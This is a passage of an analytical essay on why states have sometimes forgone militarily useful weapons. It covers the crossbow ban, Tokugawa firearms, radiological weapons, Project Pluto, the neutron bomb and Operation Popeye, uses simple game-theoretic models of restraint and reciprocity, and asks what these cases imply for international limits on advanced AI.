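# When states forgo militarily useful technologies and what that predicts for advanced AI

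## What counts as holding back, and why theory says states should not

States have at times declined to build, field or use weapons they could have had. Most of the governments that began or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up, and the armies that fought the Second World War in Europe left large stocks of poison gas almost untouched. At other times restraint has collapsed. The 1936 rules against sinking merchant ships without warning lasted only months once war broke out. Historians and political scientists study both kinds of case to learn why states hold back and why they stop doing so.

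The question now applies to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the strongest models of late 2026. Some researchers and officials want states to agree on limits. Many who call such limits hopeless rely on the argument, which predates computers, that no state can safely go without a powerful weapon its rivals may build.

Restraint is a state's decision not to develop, deploy or use a weapon that it could have had and that promised some military gain. Arms control is an agreement, formal or tacit, that limits the research, production, fielding or use of weapons. The two often go together, but a government can cancel a weapon for its own reasons without any agreement, or sign a treaty and cheat. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, defines restraint more strictly as a decision to "withhold indefinitely from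 the development, or at least deployment" of a technology. That definition excludes a ten-year pause, and it also excludes keeping a full arsenal but never using it. The broader definition includes both, and leaving them out would exclude some of the best-documented cases.

### Stages and tests

A government can hold back in several ways. It can decline to develop a weapon, as the United States did with Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb. It can design and even test a weapon but never issue it to its forces. It can issue the weapon but not use it, as the European armies did with gas in the Second World War. Or it can keep the weapon but limit the number, as the main naval powers did with battleships in 1922.

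The stage at which a state holds back affects how quickly it can reverse the decision. An army that already stocks gas shells can do so overnight, while a government that never trained the chemists needs years, and its rivals have a fair chance of noticing. Early restraint is therefore more durable. It also leaves the least evidence, since a weapon that nobody built has no factory and often no budget line, which makes cases hard to count.

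An unbuilt weapon counts as a case of restraint only if three conditions hold. Engineers of the time must have been able to make it at a price the state could pay. Someone in power, not just an inventor, must have wanted it. And the people who decided must have expected a military gain, judged by what they knew then, even if later events proved them wrong. A case that fails any of these tests is one of technical failure or indifference.

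The test of expected gain is the hardest to apply, because gain comes in degrees and a low estimate of it is a common reason for giving up a weapon. A weapon meets the test if the state expected any gain from it, however small. But cases of small expected gain are weak evidence, since turning down a small advantage shows little about how a state would treat a large one.

### The argument for inevitability

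In its general form the argument against restraint has four premises.

1. Rivals punish the weak. A state that falls behind in arms risks attack or coercion.
2. The weapon gives an advantage to a state that has it over one that does not.
3. No authority above states can enforce a promise to do without it.
4. A state that breaks such a promise can hide the fact for long enough to profit.

The argument implies that each state will arm, even where all of them would be safer if none did. Maas, who thinks this too pessimistic, notes that by this reasoning states will not hold back alone, because the advantage is too strong, or together, because a ban on a fast-moving technology is too hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

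Game theorists express the same reasoning in a two-by-two table. Two states, A and B, each choose once between holding back and arming, without knowing the other's choice. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the prisoner's dilemma, each state ranks arming alone first (4), then mutual restraint (3), mutual arming (2), and holding back alone (1). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

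| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A does better by arming in either case, so A arms. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had held back.

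Trust does not change this result. Suppose the payoffs are amounts and not just ranks, and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A. Arming is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. The gap is 1 at every value of *p*, so A does better by arming even if it is certain that B will keep its word.

Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes mutual restraint each state's favorite outcome and arming alone its second favorite. A government might rank the outcomes this way if the weapon is expensive or dangerous to its owner, or if it expects the rival to catch up quickly and cancel the lead. These payoffs define an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

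| Assurance game | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on B's. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from holding back and 2 + *p* from arming, so A should hold back when *p* is greater than one half.

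That threshold is higher the more harmful misplaced trust would be. If *s* is the payoff of a state that holds back while the other arms, the required confidence is (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*). This is one half when *s* is 1, but nine tenths when being caught without the weapon would be a catastrophe, say *s* = −7. In that case, two governments can both sincerely prefer a world without the weapon and still both build it, because neither is nine-tenths sure the other will hold back.

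Changing a single preference therefore changes the prediction a good deal. Reassurance and inspection can settle the outcome of an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they achieve nothing unless they change what a state can expect to gain by cheating. Enforcement can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that a state that arms alone faces a penalty worth 3 if others catch it, and that they catch it with probability *q*. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 4 − 3*q*, which is below the 3 for mutual restraint once *q* passes one third. The prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the premises about enforcement and concealment, and if either is wrong by enough, the argument for inevitability fails.

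An arms race is not enough to show which game the states were playing, because mutual arming is a stable outcome in both games. Long mutual restraint without an enforcer is stronger evidence, because it is not a stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But it could also occur in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since real rivals meet many times and can respond to a violation once they discover it. Models of AI races add other factors, such as the possibility of an accident that harms everyone.

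### When competition decides

The broader version of the argument concerns whole societies over long periods. Technological determinists hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they steer it. Their main opponents, the social constructivists, study how particular machines came about and find people choosing, quarrelling and changing course. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two in a February 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argued that a new technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". In his view, many groups can ignore an invention, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

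Dafoe attaches conditions to this claim that matter more for restraint than the claim itself. First, the effect of competition appears only across many societies and long stretches of time. Over months or years, ideas and individual decisions explain most of what happens. Second, the technology must confer a real functional advantage, and some group must adopt it. Finally, the competitive pressure must reach the group that abstains. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still moves governments. Leaders act on that fear in advance, so competition can shape their decisions even in peacetime.

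Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, offer some support for the link between rivalry and adoption. They argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion. But states under pressure do not always adapt. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, start from the fact that Meiji Japan modernised its state apparatus and Qing China failed to. Dafoe's theory is consistent with China's failure, since it allows for states that do not adapt and decline as a result. However, because the theory fits either adoption or decline, over an unspecified number of decades, it gives little help in predicting what one government will do about one weapon in the next ten years.

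In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), the economist Matt Clancy reaches a compatible view from the study of innovation. He suspects that the major families of technology tend to turn up eventually, whatever path history takes, but that policy can have a big effect on their timing, order and details. Restraint is mostly a matter of timing and details, so even if someone will eventually build a technology, decades may pass before anyone does.

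### The crossbow and the gun

Two old examples recur in this debate, one as a failure and the other as a success. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, under Pope Innocent II, forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians on pain of excommunication and called the art of crossbowmen and archers hateful to God. The ban failed, and kings went on hiring crossbowmen. One of those kings, Richard I of England, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. His brother John had to promise in Magna Carta in 1215 to send foreign crossbowmen out of the country. Genoese crossbowmen fought for France at Crécy in 1346.

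The crossbow easily passes the tests. It was on the market, rulers wanted it, and it let a man with modest training kill an armoured knight. Europe was full of rival lords, and the pope had no army that could punish them all. Everybody could see who was violating his ban. It failed because no one punished the violators, which suggests that detecting violations achieves little without a response.

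Japan is the supposed success. Portuguese-style matchlock guns arrived in the 1540s, and within a few decades Japanese armies used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then turned away from firearms and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock. The historian Watt, in *A Giant Step Back* (1979), enjoyed the story but doubted its lessons. Readers worried about nuclear weapons had reason to like the story, and it spread into writing on gun control and technology. Maas lists a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers at the time, among his cases of restraint. Dafoe said in the 2025 interview that Japan "lost the technology".

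Historians of Japan have mostly rejected the claim that the country gave up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together their findings from domain records, which list many guns. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 and the warrior class had 200. The "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered peasants to give up all arms, but in practice officials cared about who wore swords in public, because swords marked a man as a warrior. Guns were useful against boar and deer. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639.

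Perrin has some defenders. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, objects that critics go from showing that Perrin got the causes wrong to concluding that Japan did not abandon firearms. The researcher Alexander Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), holds that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns. Production certainly fell. The gunsmiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 and no more than about 500 a year by the end of the century. The critics' and defenders' accounts are more compatible than either side suggests, since Japan made few new guns but kept a large ageing stock, perhaps 150,000 to 200,000, and the knowledge of how guns worked.

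The way people used guns did change, and this is a more interesting example of restraint than the one Perrin thought he had found. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would fire on the other. Villagers brought guns to protests to give signals. In the mid-eighteenth century the central government generally forbade lords to shoot at protesters unless the protesters had used firearms first. This is reciprocity, in which each side holds back because the other does, and for as long as the other does.

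Neither version is much evidence about rival states. The regional lords had the most reason to want new guns, and the shogunate had the most reason to keep guns from them. The shogunate was strong enough to enforce limits within Japan, but no such authority exists between states. Japan also faced little pressure from outside rivals. It fought no foreign war between the failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s and the nineteenth century. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea gave Japan a freedom it would not have had on the steppes of Asia. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen, and its successors were importing Western industry and arms as fast as they could. Japan's choice lasted for two centuries while competition was weak and ended soon after competition returned,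 as Dafoe's conditions predict, even though his account of the guns themselves is wrong.

### Counting the cases

Since both famous examples are in doubt as evidence about restraint in general, we need more cases. Maas's list is the broadest. It includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control, space-based missile defences, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He thinks even this list is an undercount. People remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties, but proposals that nobody built get little mention, if their records survive at all. In hindsight, readers also tend to assume that a weapon a government dropped could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable.

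In *No True Scotland*, a post on his blog criticalmaas, Maas extends the point about lost evidence with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were far larger than almost anything in Rome. They burned down, and nobody now knows exactly what they looked like. Maas wants scholars to consider evidence from premodern societies rather than exclude it as too remote. That is reasonable if the facts are sound, but Tokugawa Japan shows how easily people can keep repeating a striking case whose facts are doubtful.

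Critics make the opposite complaint, that many of the listed technologies were simply bad. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine. A plainer explanation is that batteries of the time stored too little energy. Several other entries fail the tests for restraint by his own description. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because they chose to forgo it. Maas accepts that some projects died because officials judged them unworkable or too costly. He replies that worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure stopped a few others, so "scientific unviability" is not the only barrier.

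The two errors pull an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that states have faced 40 weapons that pass all the tests and have turned down 10, a rate of 25 per cent. If historians forget five of those ten, the apparent rate is 5 out of 35, or 14 per cent. If the people compiling cases remember all ten but add ten weapons that no state could have used, it is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. Nobody knows the size of either error. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than rational self-interest would suggest. He may be right, but a list of cases cannot establish this without a matching list of useful weapons that states chose to pursue. The list is more useful as a source of causes to examine one at a time. Maas has rated his candidate cases for the strength of the restraint and for how well each transfers to advanced AI, and he describes the ratings as subjective.

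The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition and covers fewer cases. It looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Ethical objections and risks to distant people qualify as reasons, but fear for oneself does not. A state that does not use its gas shells because the enemy would retaliate in kind therefore does not count. By design, the definition excludes a large part of military restraint and keeps the part that self-interest explains worst.

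AI Impacts' catalogue *Incentivized technologies not pursued* shows how hard such cases are to establish. As of October 2023, it had three investigated entries, none of them a weapon: geoengineering to cool the climate, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It listed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines together on one line, as plausible cases not yet investigated. Maas counts Excalibur, an American project for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among weapons that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts put it in a separate list of uninvestigated cases, for technologies that actors failed to pursue for other reasons.

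The value at stake in the three investigated cases is very large. For geoengineering, the catalogue puts it at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (April 2023), Rick Korzekwa concluded from the cases that social norms can block a valuable technology, above all when regulators back them up. Regulators also have reason to be cautious because they take the blame for approvals that go wrong and get little credit for those that go well. His main doubt was whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can sell, and a vaccine maker might have earned little more by finishing a month or two sooner. The incentive could have been closer to ten billion dollars than to a trillion. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier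 for its developers to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to forgo.

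## Weapons dropped because they promised too little

Korzekwa doubts his civilian cases because nobody may have had much to gain from the technologies. This also suggests the simplest explanation of military restraint. A government compares a proposed weapon with what it already has or could buy for the same money, and drops it if the gain is too small after costs and side effects.

Suppose a new missile would be worth 10 to a state with no other way to destroy the same targets. If the state's existing missiles already provide 8 of that, the new one adds only 2. If building it means a loss of 3 in money, accidents and trouble with allies, the state is better off without it, even though the missile works. As long as those numbers hold, this is true whether or not a rival builds one, so the state can forgo the missile without a treaty, trust or inspectors. But the choice depends on how useful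 the existing missiles remain. If the rival finds a defence that cuts their value from 8 to 4, the new missile adds 6, and the state is better off building it.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941, before anyone knew whether an atomic bomb would work, a committee of American scientists listed it first among the military uses of atomic fission, as Bidgood, Meyer and Potter recount in *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*. After the war, planners hoped to use it to make factories or land unusable to an enemy. Some thought it more humane than other weapons because contamination need not kill anyone at once.

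The Army Chemical Corps tested radiological bombs at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah from October 1949 to September 1952. *Intentional Atmospheric Releases of Radioactive Material*, a US Defense Department history, shows that the Corps was far from a usable weapon. The tests released about 13,690 curies (a unit of radioactivity) in total, while an attack would have needed millions of curies per square mile. The material also had to stay dangerous for weeks or months, but not for so long that American troops could never cross the ground. The Corps used tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity in about 115 days. A bomb stored for a year would keep only about a ninth of its radioactivity, so the Army would have had to replace its stockpile continually.

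In 1953 the Corps wanted bigger tests and new facilities, but its planned radiological budget for the next fiscal year fell from $4.33 million to $222,000. The Korean War was ending, military spending was falling, and the growing nuclear arsenal made radiological bombs less necessary.

The Soviet Union also had a radiological weapons programme, and its military tested radioactive substances on Lake Ladoga from 1950 to 1953, according to The Moscow Times' *Northern Russia’s Lake Ladoga Islands Emit Dangerous Radiation Levels*. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter (2020) compared the US and Soviet programmes in *Death Dust*. In an interview of the same title, they told Morgan Kaplan that both programmes faded because the weapons were hard to produce and maintain, seemed less useful than chemical or nuclear ones, and met no threat that seemed urgent. In the United States, producing plutonium for atomic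 bombs took priority. The Soviet programme had more powerful supporters and lasted until about 1958, when those supporters were no longer involved.

The American and Soviet governments did not negotiate about stopping. In *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), an episode of The International Security Podcast, Bidgood said the United States seems to have known nothing of the Soviet work. Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about the American work and probably overestimated American interest. The Soviet programme ended after the American one. American ignorance may have helped end the American programme, because evidence of a Soviet programme could have given the Chemical Corps a much better case for its budget. Bidgood and colleagues therefore call the outcome "by no means preordained".

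Other states tried later. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s, hoping to deny ground to Iranian troops, but the tests failed. Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, in a 2023 book also called *Death Dust*, found no evidence that any country had ever deployed such weapons. No treaty specifically bans them. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed one in Geneva in 1979, long after dropping their own programmes, but could not get enough support.

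### Project Pluto and its Russian successor

Project Pluto was an American attempt to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission started in 1957. Its engine was a ramjet, in which the missile's own speed forces air in at the front, heat expands the air, and thrust comes out at the back. Pluto's engineers heated the air with a nuclear reactor that had almost no shielding, instead of burning fuel. In May 1964 the engine ran at full power for five minutes on the ground in Nevada, and inspectors found no damage.

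It was a formidable weapon on paper. *Pluto* (1964), an admiring article that Air & Space Forces Magazine published while Congress was deciding the project's future, described a missile that could fly at three times the speed of sound, 500 feet above the ground, for at least a day. No existing air defence could stop it. The article said 100 such missiles would cost under $1 billion and have the striking power of sixty Polaris submarines, each carrying sixteen nuclear missiles.

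The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not want Pluto. His department considered its existing ballistic missiles, on land and in submarines, invulnerable for far into the future, and they would reach their targets sooner than Pluto. The department still asked for about $20 million a year to continue Pluto as research. Congress had supported the project for years, but its committees would not keep paying for a weapon that no one intended to order. The House Appropriations Committee allowed $1 million to mothball it, and the government cancelled it on 1 July 1964, after spending about $260 million.

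The missile's side effects also counted against it. Its engine would have released radioactive particles in flight, and nobody had a good place to test it. One plan was to fly it in figure-eights near Wake Island and then sink the reactor in the Pacific. In wartime the missile might have had to cross allied countries at low altitude. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* lists the missile's provocative character among the reasons for cancellation. The Pentagon might have tolerated these problems in a weapon it badly needed.

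Air & Space Forces Magazine had warned that ballistic missiles would lose their value if an enemy learned to shoot them down, while a low-flying nuclear missile would not. The Pentagon rejected that argument in 1964, but it reappeared in Russia half a century later. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, among new weapons that would make American-led missile defences "useless". Scientific American noted the missile's resemblance to Pluto.

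Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts doubted that Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, worked. In October 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that it had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours. Norway's military intelligence chief confirmed the launch. In August 2026, The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both aircraft Russia uses to track missile tests had arrived at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site.

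Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, a quarter of the speed planned for Pluto, so the missile would be easier to shoot down than Pluto. Russia also has far more ballistic missile warheads than current American defences could stop, so by McNamara's reasoning it hardly needs the Burevestnik. Putin may want the missile in case those defences improve, or he may value the prestige. Either way, Russia pursued a kind of weapon that the United States had rejected as superfluous sixty years earlier.

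### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb is harder to explain if states give up only bad weapons. It is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast and heat. In the 1970s, NATO expected to face large numbers of Soviet tanks in Germany. Neutrons penetrate armour, so the weapon could kill tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. NATO's existing short-range nuclear weapons could also stop a tank column, but they would have wrecked more of the country it was defending. Supporters therefore thought a threat to use neutron bombs would be more believable.

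Opponents feared the same thing, that leaders might be quicker to start a nuclear war if they found the weapon easier to use. After the *Washington Post* revealed the programme in June 1977, protests spread through Western Europe, and more than a million people signed a Dutch petition against the bomb. The Soviet government encouraged the campaign. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, used up political support preparing his party to accept the weapon. But President Jimmy Carter deferred production in April 1978 because he did not want to build it for allies who would not openly ask for it.

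Ronald Reagan reversed the decision in August 1981. The United States built several hundred neutron warheads for missiles and artillery but kept them on its own soil and never deployed them in Europe, where they were meant to be used. By the early 1990s it was scrapping all its short-range land-based nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count neutron bombs as a case of tacit Soviet-American restraint. That is a fair description of deployment but not of American production under Reagan.

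China began work on a neutron bomb in 1977, tested a design in 1988 and announced in 1999 that it had mastered the technology. It apparently never deployed one. China, too, had faced Soviet tank divisions across a land border, and improved relations with Moscow in the late 1980s may have removed much of the need for the weapon. Keeping the design cost little and preserved the option to build the weapon later.

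### Making rain over Laos

The United States used weather modification for five years before giving it up. From March 1967 to July 1972, in Operation Popeye, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. In about 2,600 sorties, the crews released silver iodide and lead iodide, around which water droplets freeze, to prolong the monsoon and turn the roads to mud.

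Nobody could tell how well the operation worked. Military intelligence estimated that it increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in some areas, but could not reliably separate the added rain from an ordinary wet season. The operation was cheap, and commanders could point to muddy roads, so they had little reason to stop. But bombs also closed roads, and photographs could confirm the results.

Newspaper reports in 1971 and 1972 exposed the secret American rainmaking operations. Senator Claiborne Pell led a campaign for a ban, and the Senate endorsed one in 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union then sponsored the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977. It prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, which arguably leaves room for small operations. Lamberth and Scharre list the convention among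 successful pre-emptive regulations. It was pre-emptive for artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, but American forces had already tried rainmaking, and the United States lost little by promising not to do it again.

### Do states give up only what they do not need?

A sceptic could cite these cases as evidence that governments give up weapons they do not need and call it restraint. Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar but more careful conclusion, that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Value is high if the weapon is effective, gives unique access to targets or could decide a battle. Horribleness includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. States have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which they would have abolished first if horribleness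 alone decided the matter. Lamberth and Scharre call nuclear weapons "uniquely politically effective".

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof also treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor in whether states give up a weapon. Crootof adds that states resist banning a weapon that is the only means to some end. Even a very powerful weapon can therefore be easy to give up if something else does the same job.

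The sceptic's claim becomes circular, however, if the proof that a weapon had little value is that a state abandoned it, because no case could then count against the claim. A fair test has to use the estimates people made before the decision, and those often conflicted. Pluto's admirers thought that 100 missiles would equal 60 submarines, while McNamara saw no need for even one. The neutron bomb was as effective against tanks in 1978, when Carter deferred it, as in 1981, when Reagan approved it, but the president and relations with Moscow had changed. Protest, alliance politics and congressional budgets all influenced how much governments thought these weapons were worth.

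Scharre and Lamberth therefore call it "oversimplified" to say that no weapon with military value can be banned. But the four cases support only a modest version of that reply. Politics could tip each decision because the government had an alternative: atomic bombs instead of radioactive dust, ballistic missiles instead of Pluto, other battlefield weapons instead of neutron bombs, and ordinary bombing instead of rainmaking. None of these governments gave up a weapon that it believed it could not replace. The sceptic is therefore largely right about these cases, but wrong to assume that politics cannot affect a weapon's value.

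### Which uses of AI have substitutes

Some military uses of AI have good substitutes. A state with missile submarines that can survive a surprise attack does not need a machine to order nuclear retaliation within minutes, because its leaders can wait and decide for themselves. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country had to give up much to agree to this.

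Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are a less stable case because their advantage over remotely piloted weapons depends on whether radio links work. Where they do, a remote pilot can choose the target almost as quickly. Jamming breaks those links, so Russian and Ukrainian forces steer some drones through optical fibre, which an enemy cannot jam but which limits the drone to the length of its cable. A drone that can finish the attack alone becomes more useful as jamming improves and distances grow, just as a nuclear-powered missile became attractive again once missile defences improved.

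Other uses of AI have poor substitutes. No human crew can track and assign targets fast enough against a large salvo of missiles or drones. Human experts can search software for flaws, but there are too few to match an opponent who searches with thousands of AI agents. Governments will find it hard to forgo AI for such tasks, particularly if they need it for defence.

Giving up all advanced AI would be harder still. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity because it has so many military and civilian uses. A slightly weaker model may be good enough for paperwork or logistics, so states would give up less by limiting only the most capable systems than by accepting a general ban. In cyberwarfare or weapons research, though, a small lead might matter a great deal, and no one can say in advance how much.

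Governments also have less control over AI through their budgets than they had over Pluto. Congress could end that project by withholding a few million dollars, because nobody else wanted a nuclear ramjet. Private companies do most of the work on AI and sell it mainly to civilians, so the technology would keep advancing even if a defence ministry cancelled all its AI projects.

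## Fear of retaliation in kind

A state may also hold back a weapon it values and cannot replace if it expects an enemy to answer with the same weapon. It gives up a gain now to avoid a worse exchange later. Such reciprocity can work even between governments that hate each other, because each only has to expect that the other would notice a violation and respond.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

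In a prisoner's dilemma played once, arming is always the better choice. Suppose instead that two states face the same choice every year, with no known last year, and that each holds back until the other arms, then arms for good. The threat to arm in response is believable because once a rival has armed, a state gets 2 by arming and only 1 by holding back.

Let *T* be the yearly payoff from arming alone, *R* the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* the payoff from mutual arming. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. Leaders who expect to lose office soon, or who think they can win a war before anyone retaliates, have a low *d*. Let *k* be the detection lag, the number of years between the start of a violation and its discovery.

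A state that holds back gets *R* every year, which is worth *R* + *Rd* + *Rd*² and so on, or *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* years and *P* in every year after that, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 from the earlier table, the right-hand side is one half. If the rival discovers a violation after one year, restraint holds as long as *d* is at least 0.50. If discovery takes four years, *d* must be at least about 0.84, so states that would keep an agreement under faster detection may break it when detection is slow.

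The formula assumes that the two states become equals once the rival discovers the cheating. The cheating state might instead keep part of its lead permanently, which would raise its payoff from then on.

| Cheat's yearly payoff after discovery | *d* needed if discovery takes 1 year | *d* needed if discovery takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no lasting lead) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 (a small lasting lead) | 0.67 | 0.90 |
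| 3.5 (a large lasting lead) | no value is enough | no value is enough |

In the last row, a state that cheats gets 4 a year and then 3.5 a year. Both are more than the 3 a year it would get from restraint, so cheating pays more however patient the state is.

Delays and mistakes make restraint harder to sustain between real rivals. A state that discovers a violation at once may still need months to produce the weapon itself, and the cheat benefits during those months just as it does before discovery. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and it then arms for good, restraint lasts only about twenty years on average. A more forgiving rule, such as retaliating only for a while, survives mistakes better but punishes real cheats less. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both sides will arm if each expects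 the other to do so from the start.

### Reciprocity in 48 wars

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested whether enemies at war behave this way. His data cover violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, by Lamberth and Scharre's count. As Morrow (2009) describes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, he and his assistants divided each war into pairs of states that fought each other. They then judged each state's conduct towards each enemy on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. They scored the seriousness and the frequency of violations from 1 to 4 and combined the two scores into four levels of compliance.

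In the 947 cases with evidence, states complied fully in 41 per cent and not at all in 6 per cent. Enemies tended to behave alike. Their levels of compliance matched exactly in just over half of the comparisons and differed by more than one level in only 7 per cent. Retaliation was also fast. After one side's first violation, the estimated chance that the other would commit one within five days was almost five in six.

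In Morrow's statistical model, the link between the two sides' conduct remains after controlling for the war's intensity, which alone might make both armies behave equally badly, and for each side's influence on the other. He accepts, though, that where both sides complied, he cannot tell whether they did so from fear of retaliation or from conscience.

Treaties helped mainly by strengthening reciprocity. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, their responses to each other's violations were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Morrow thinks each side learns from ratification what the other will treat as a violation. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification did not change other governments' conduct. Democracies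 that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because they carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. This record weakens the case that democracies hold back out of general scruple.

The subject of the rule mattered more than the type of government. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians, a difference of about one full level. Morrow attributes this to how well commanders can control their soldiers. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner against orders, and the enemy may mistake the crime for policy and retaliate. Such mistakes are rarer with gas because soldiers can use it only if commanders issue it. However, the coding overstates restraint on gas, since many of these armies had none. Morrow's team assumed that any state could have made chemical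 and biological weapons, and counted a state as compliant if no specialist source reported that it had used them.

Victims that could not retaliate got little protection. Japan used gas against China from 1937, when China had none. Italy bombed civilians in Ethiopia, which had hardly any aircraft. Morrow examined early, serious violations that his model did not predict. In at least eleven of them, breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated.

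*Gaming the Laws of War*, Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, uses the treatment of prisoners in the Second World War as the clearest illustration of the theory. About 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union, unlike the Western powers, had not ratified the relevant treaty, but Nazi racial policy explains the difference at least as well. Chilton also questions how well the findings apply to later conflicts. Wars between states have become rarer, and almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification is no longer much help in predicting who will comply.

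### Gas in the First World War

One of the worst failures of Morrow's model concerns the use of gas between Britain and Germany from 1915, when both behaved much worse than it predicts. Both had accepted the 1899 Hague declaration that banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases.

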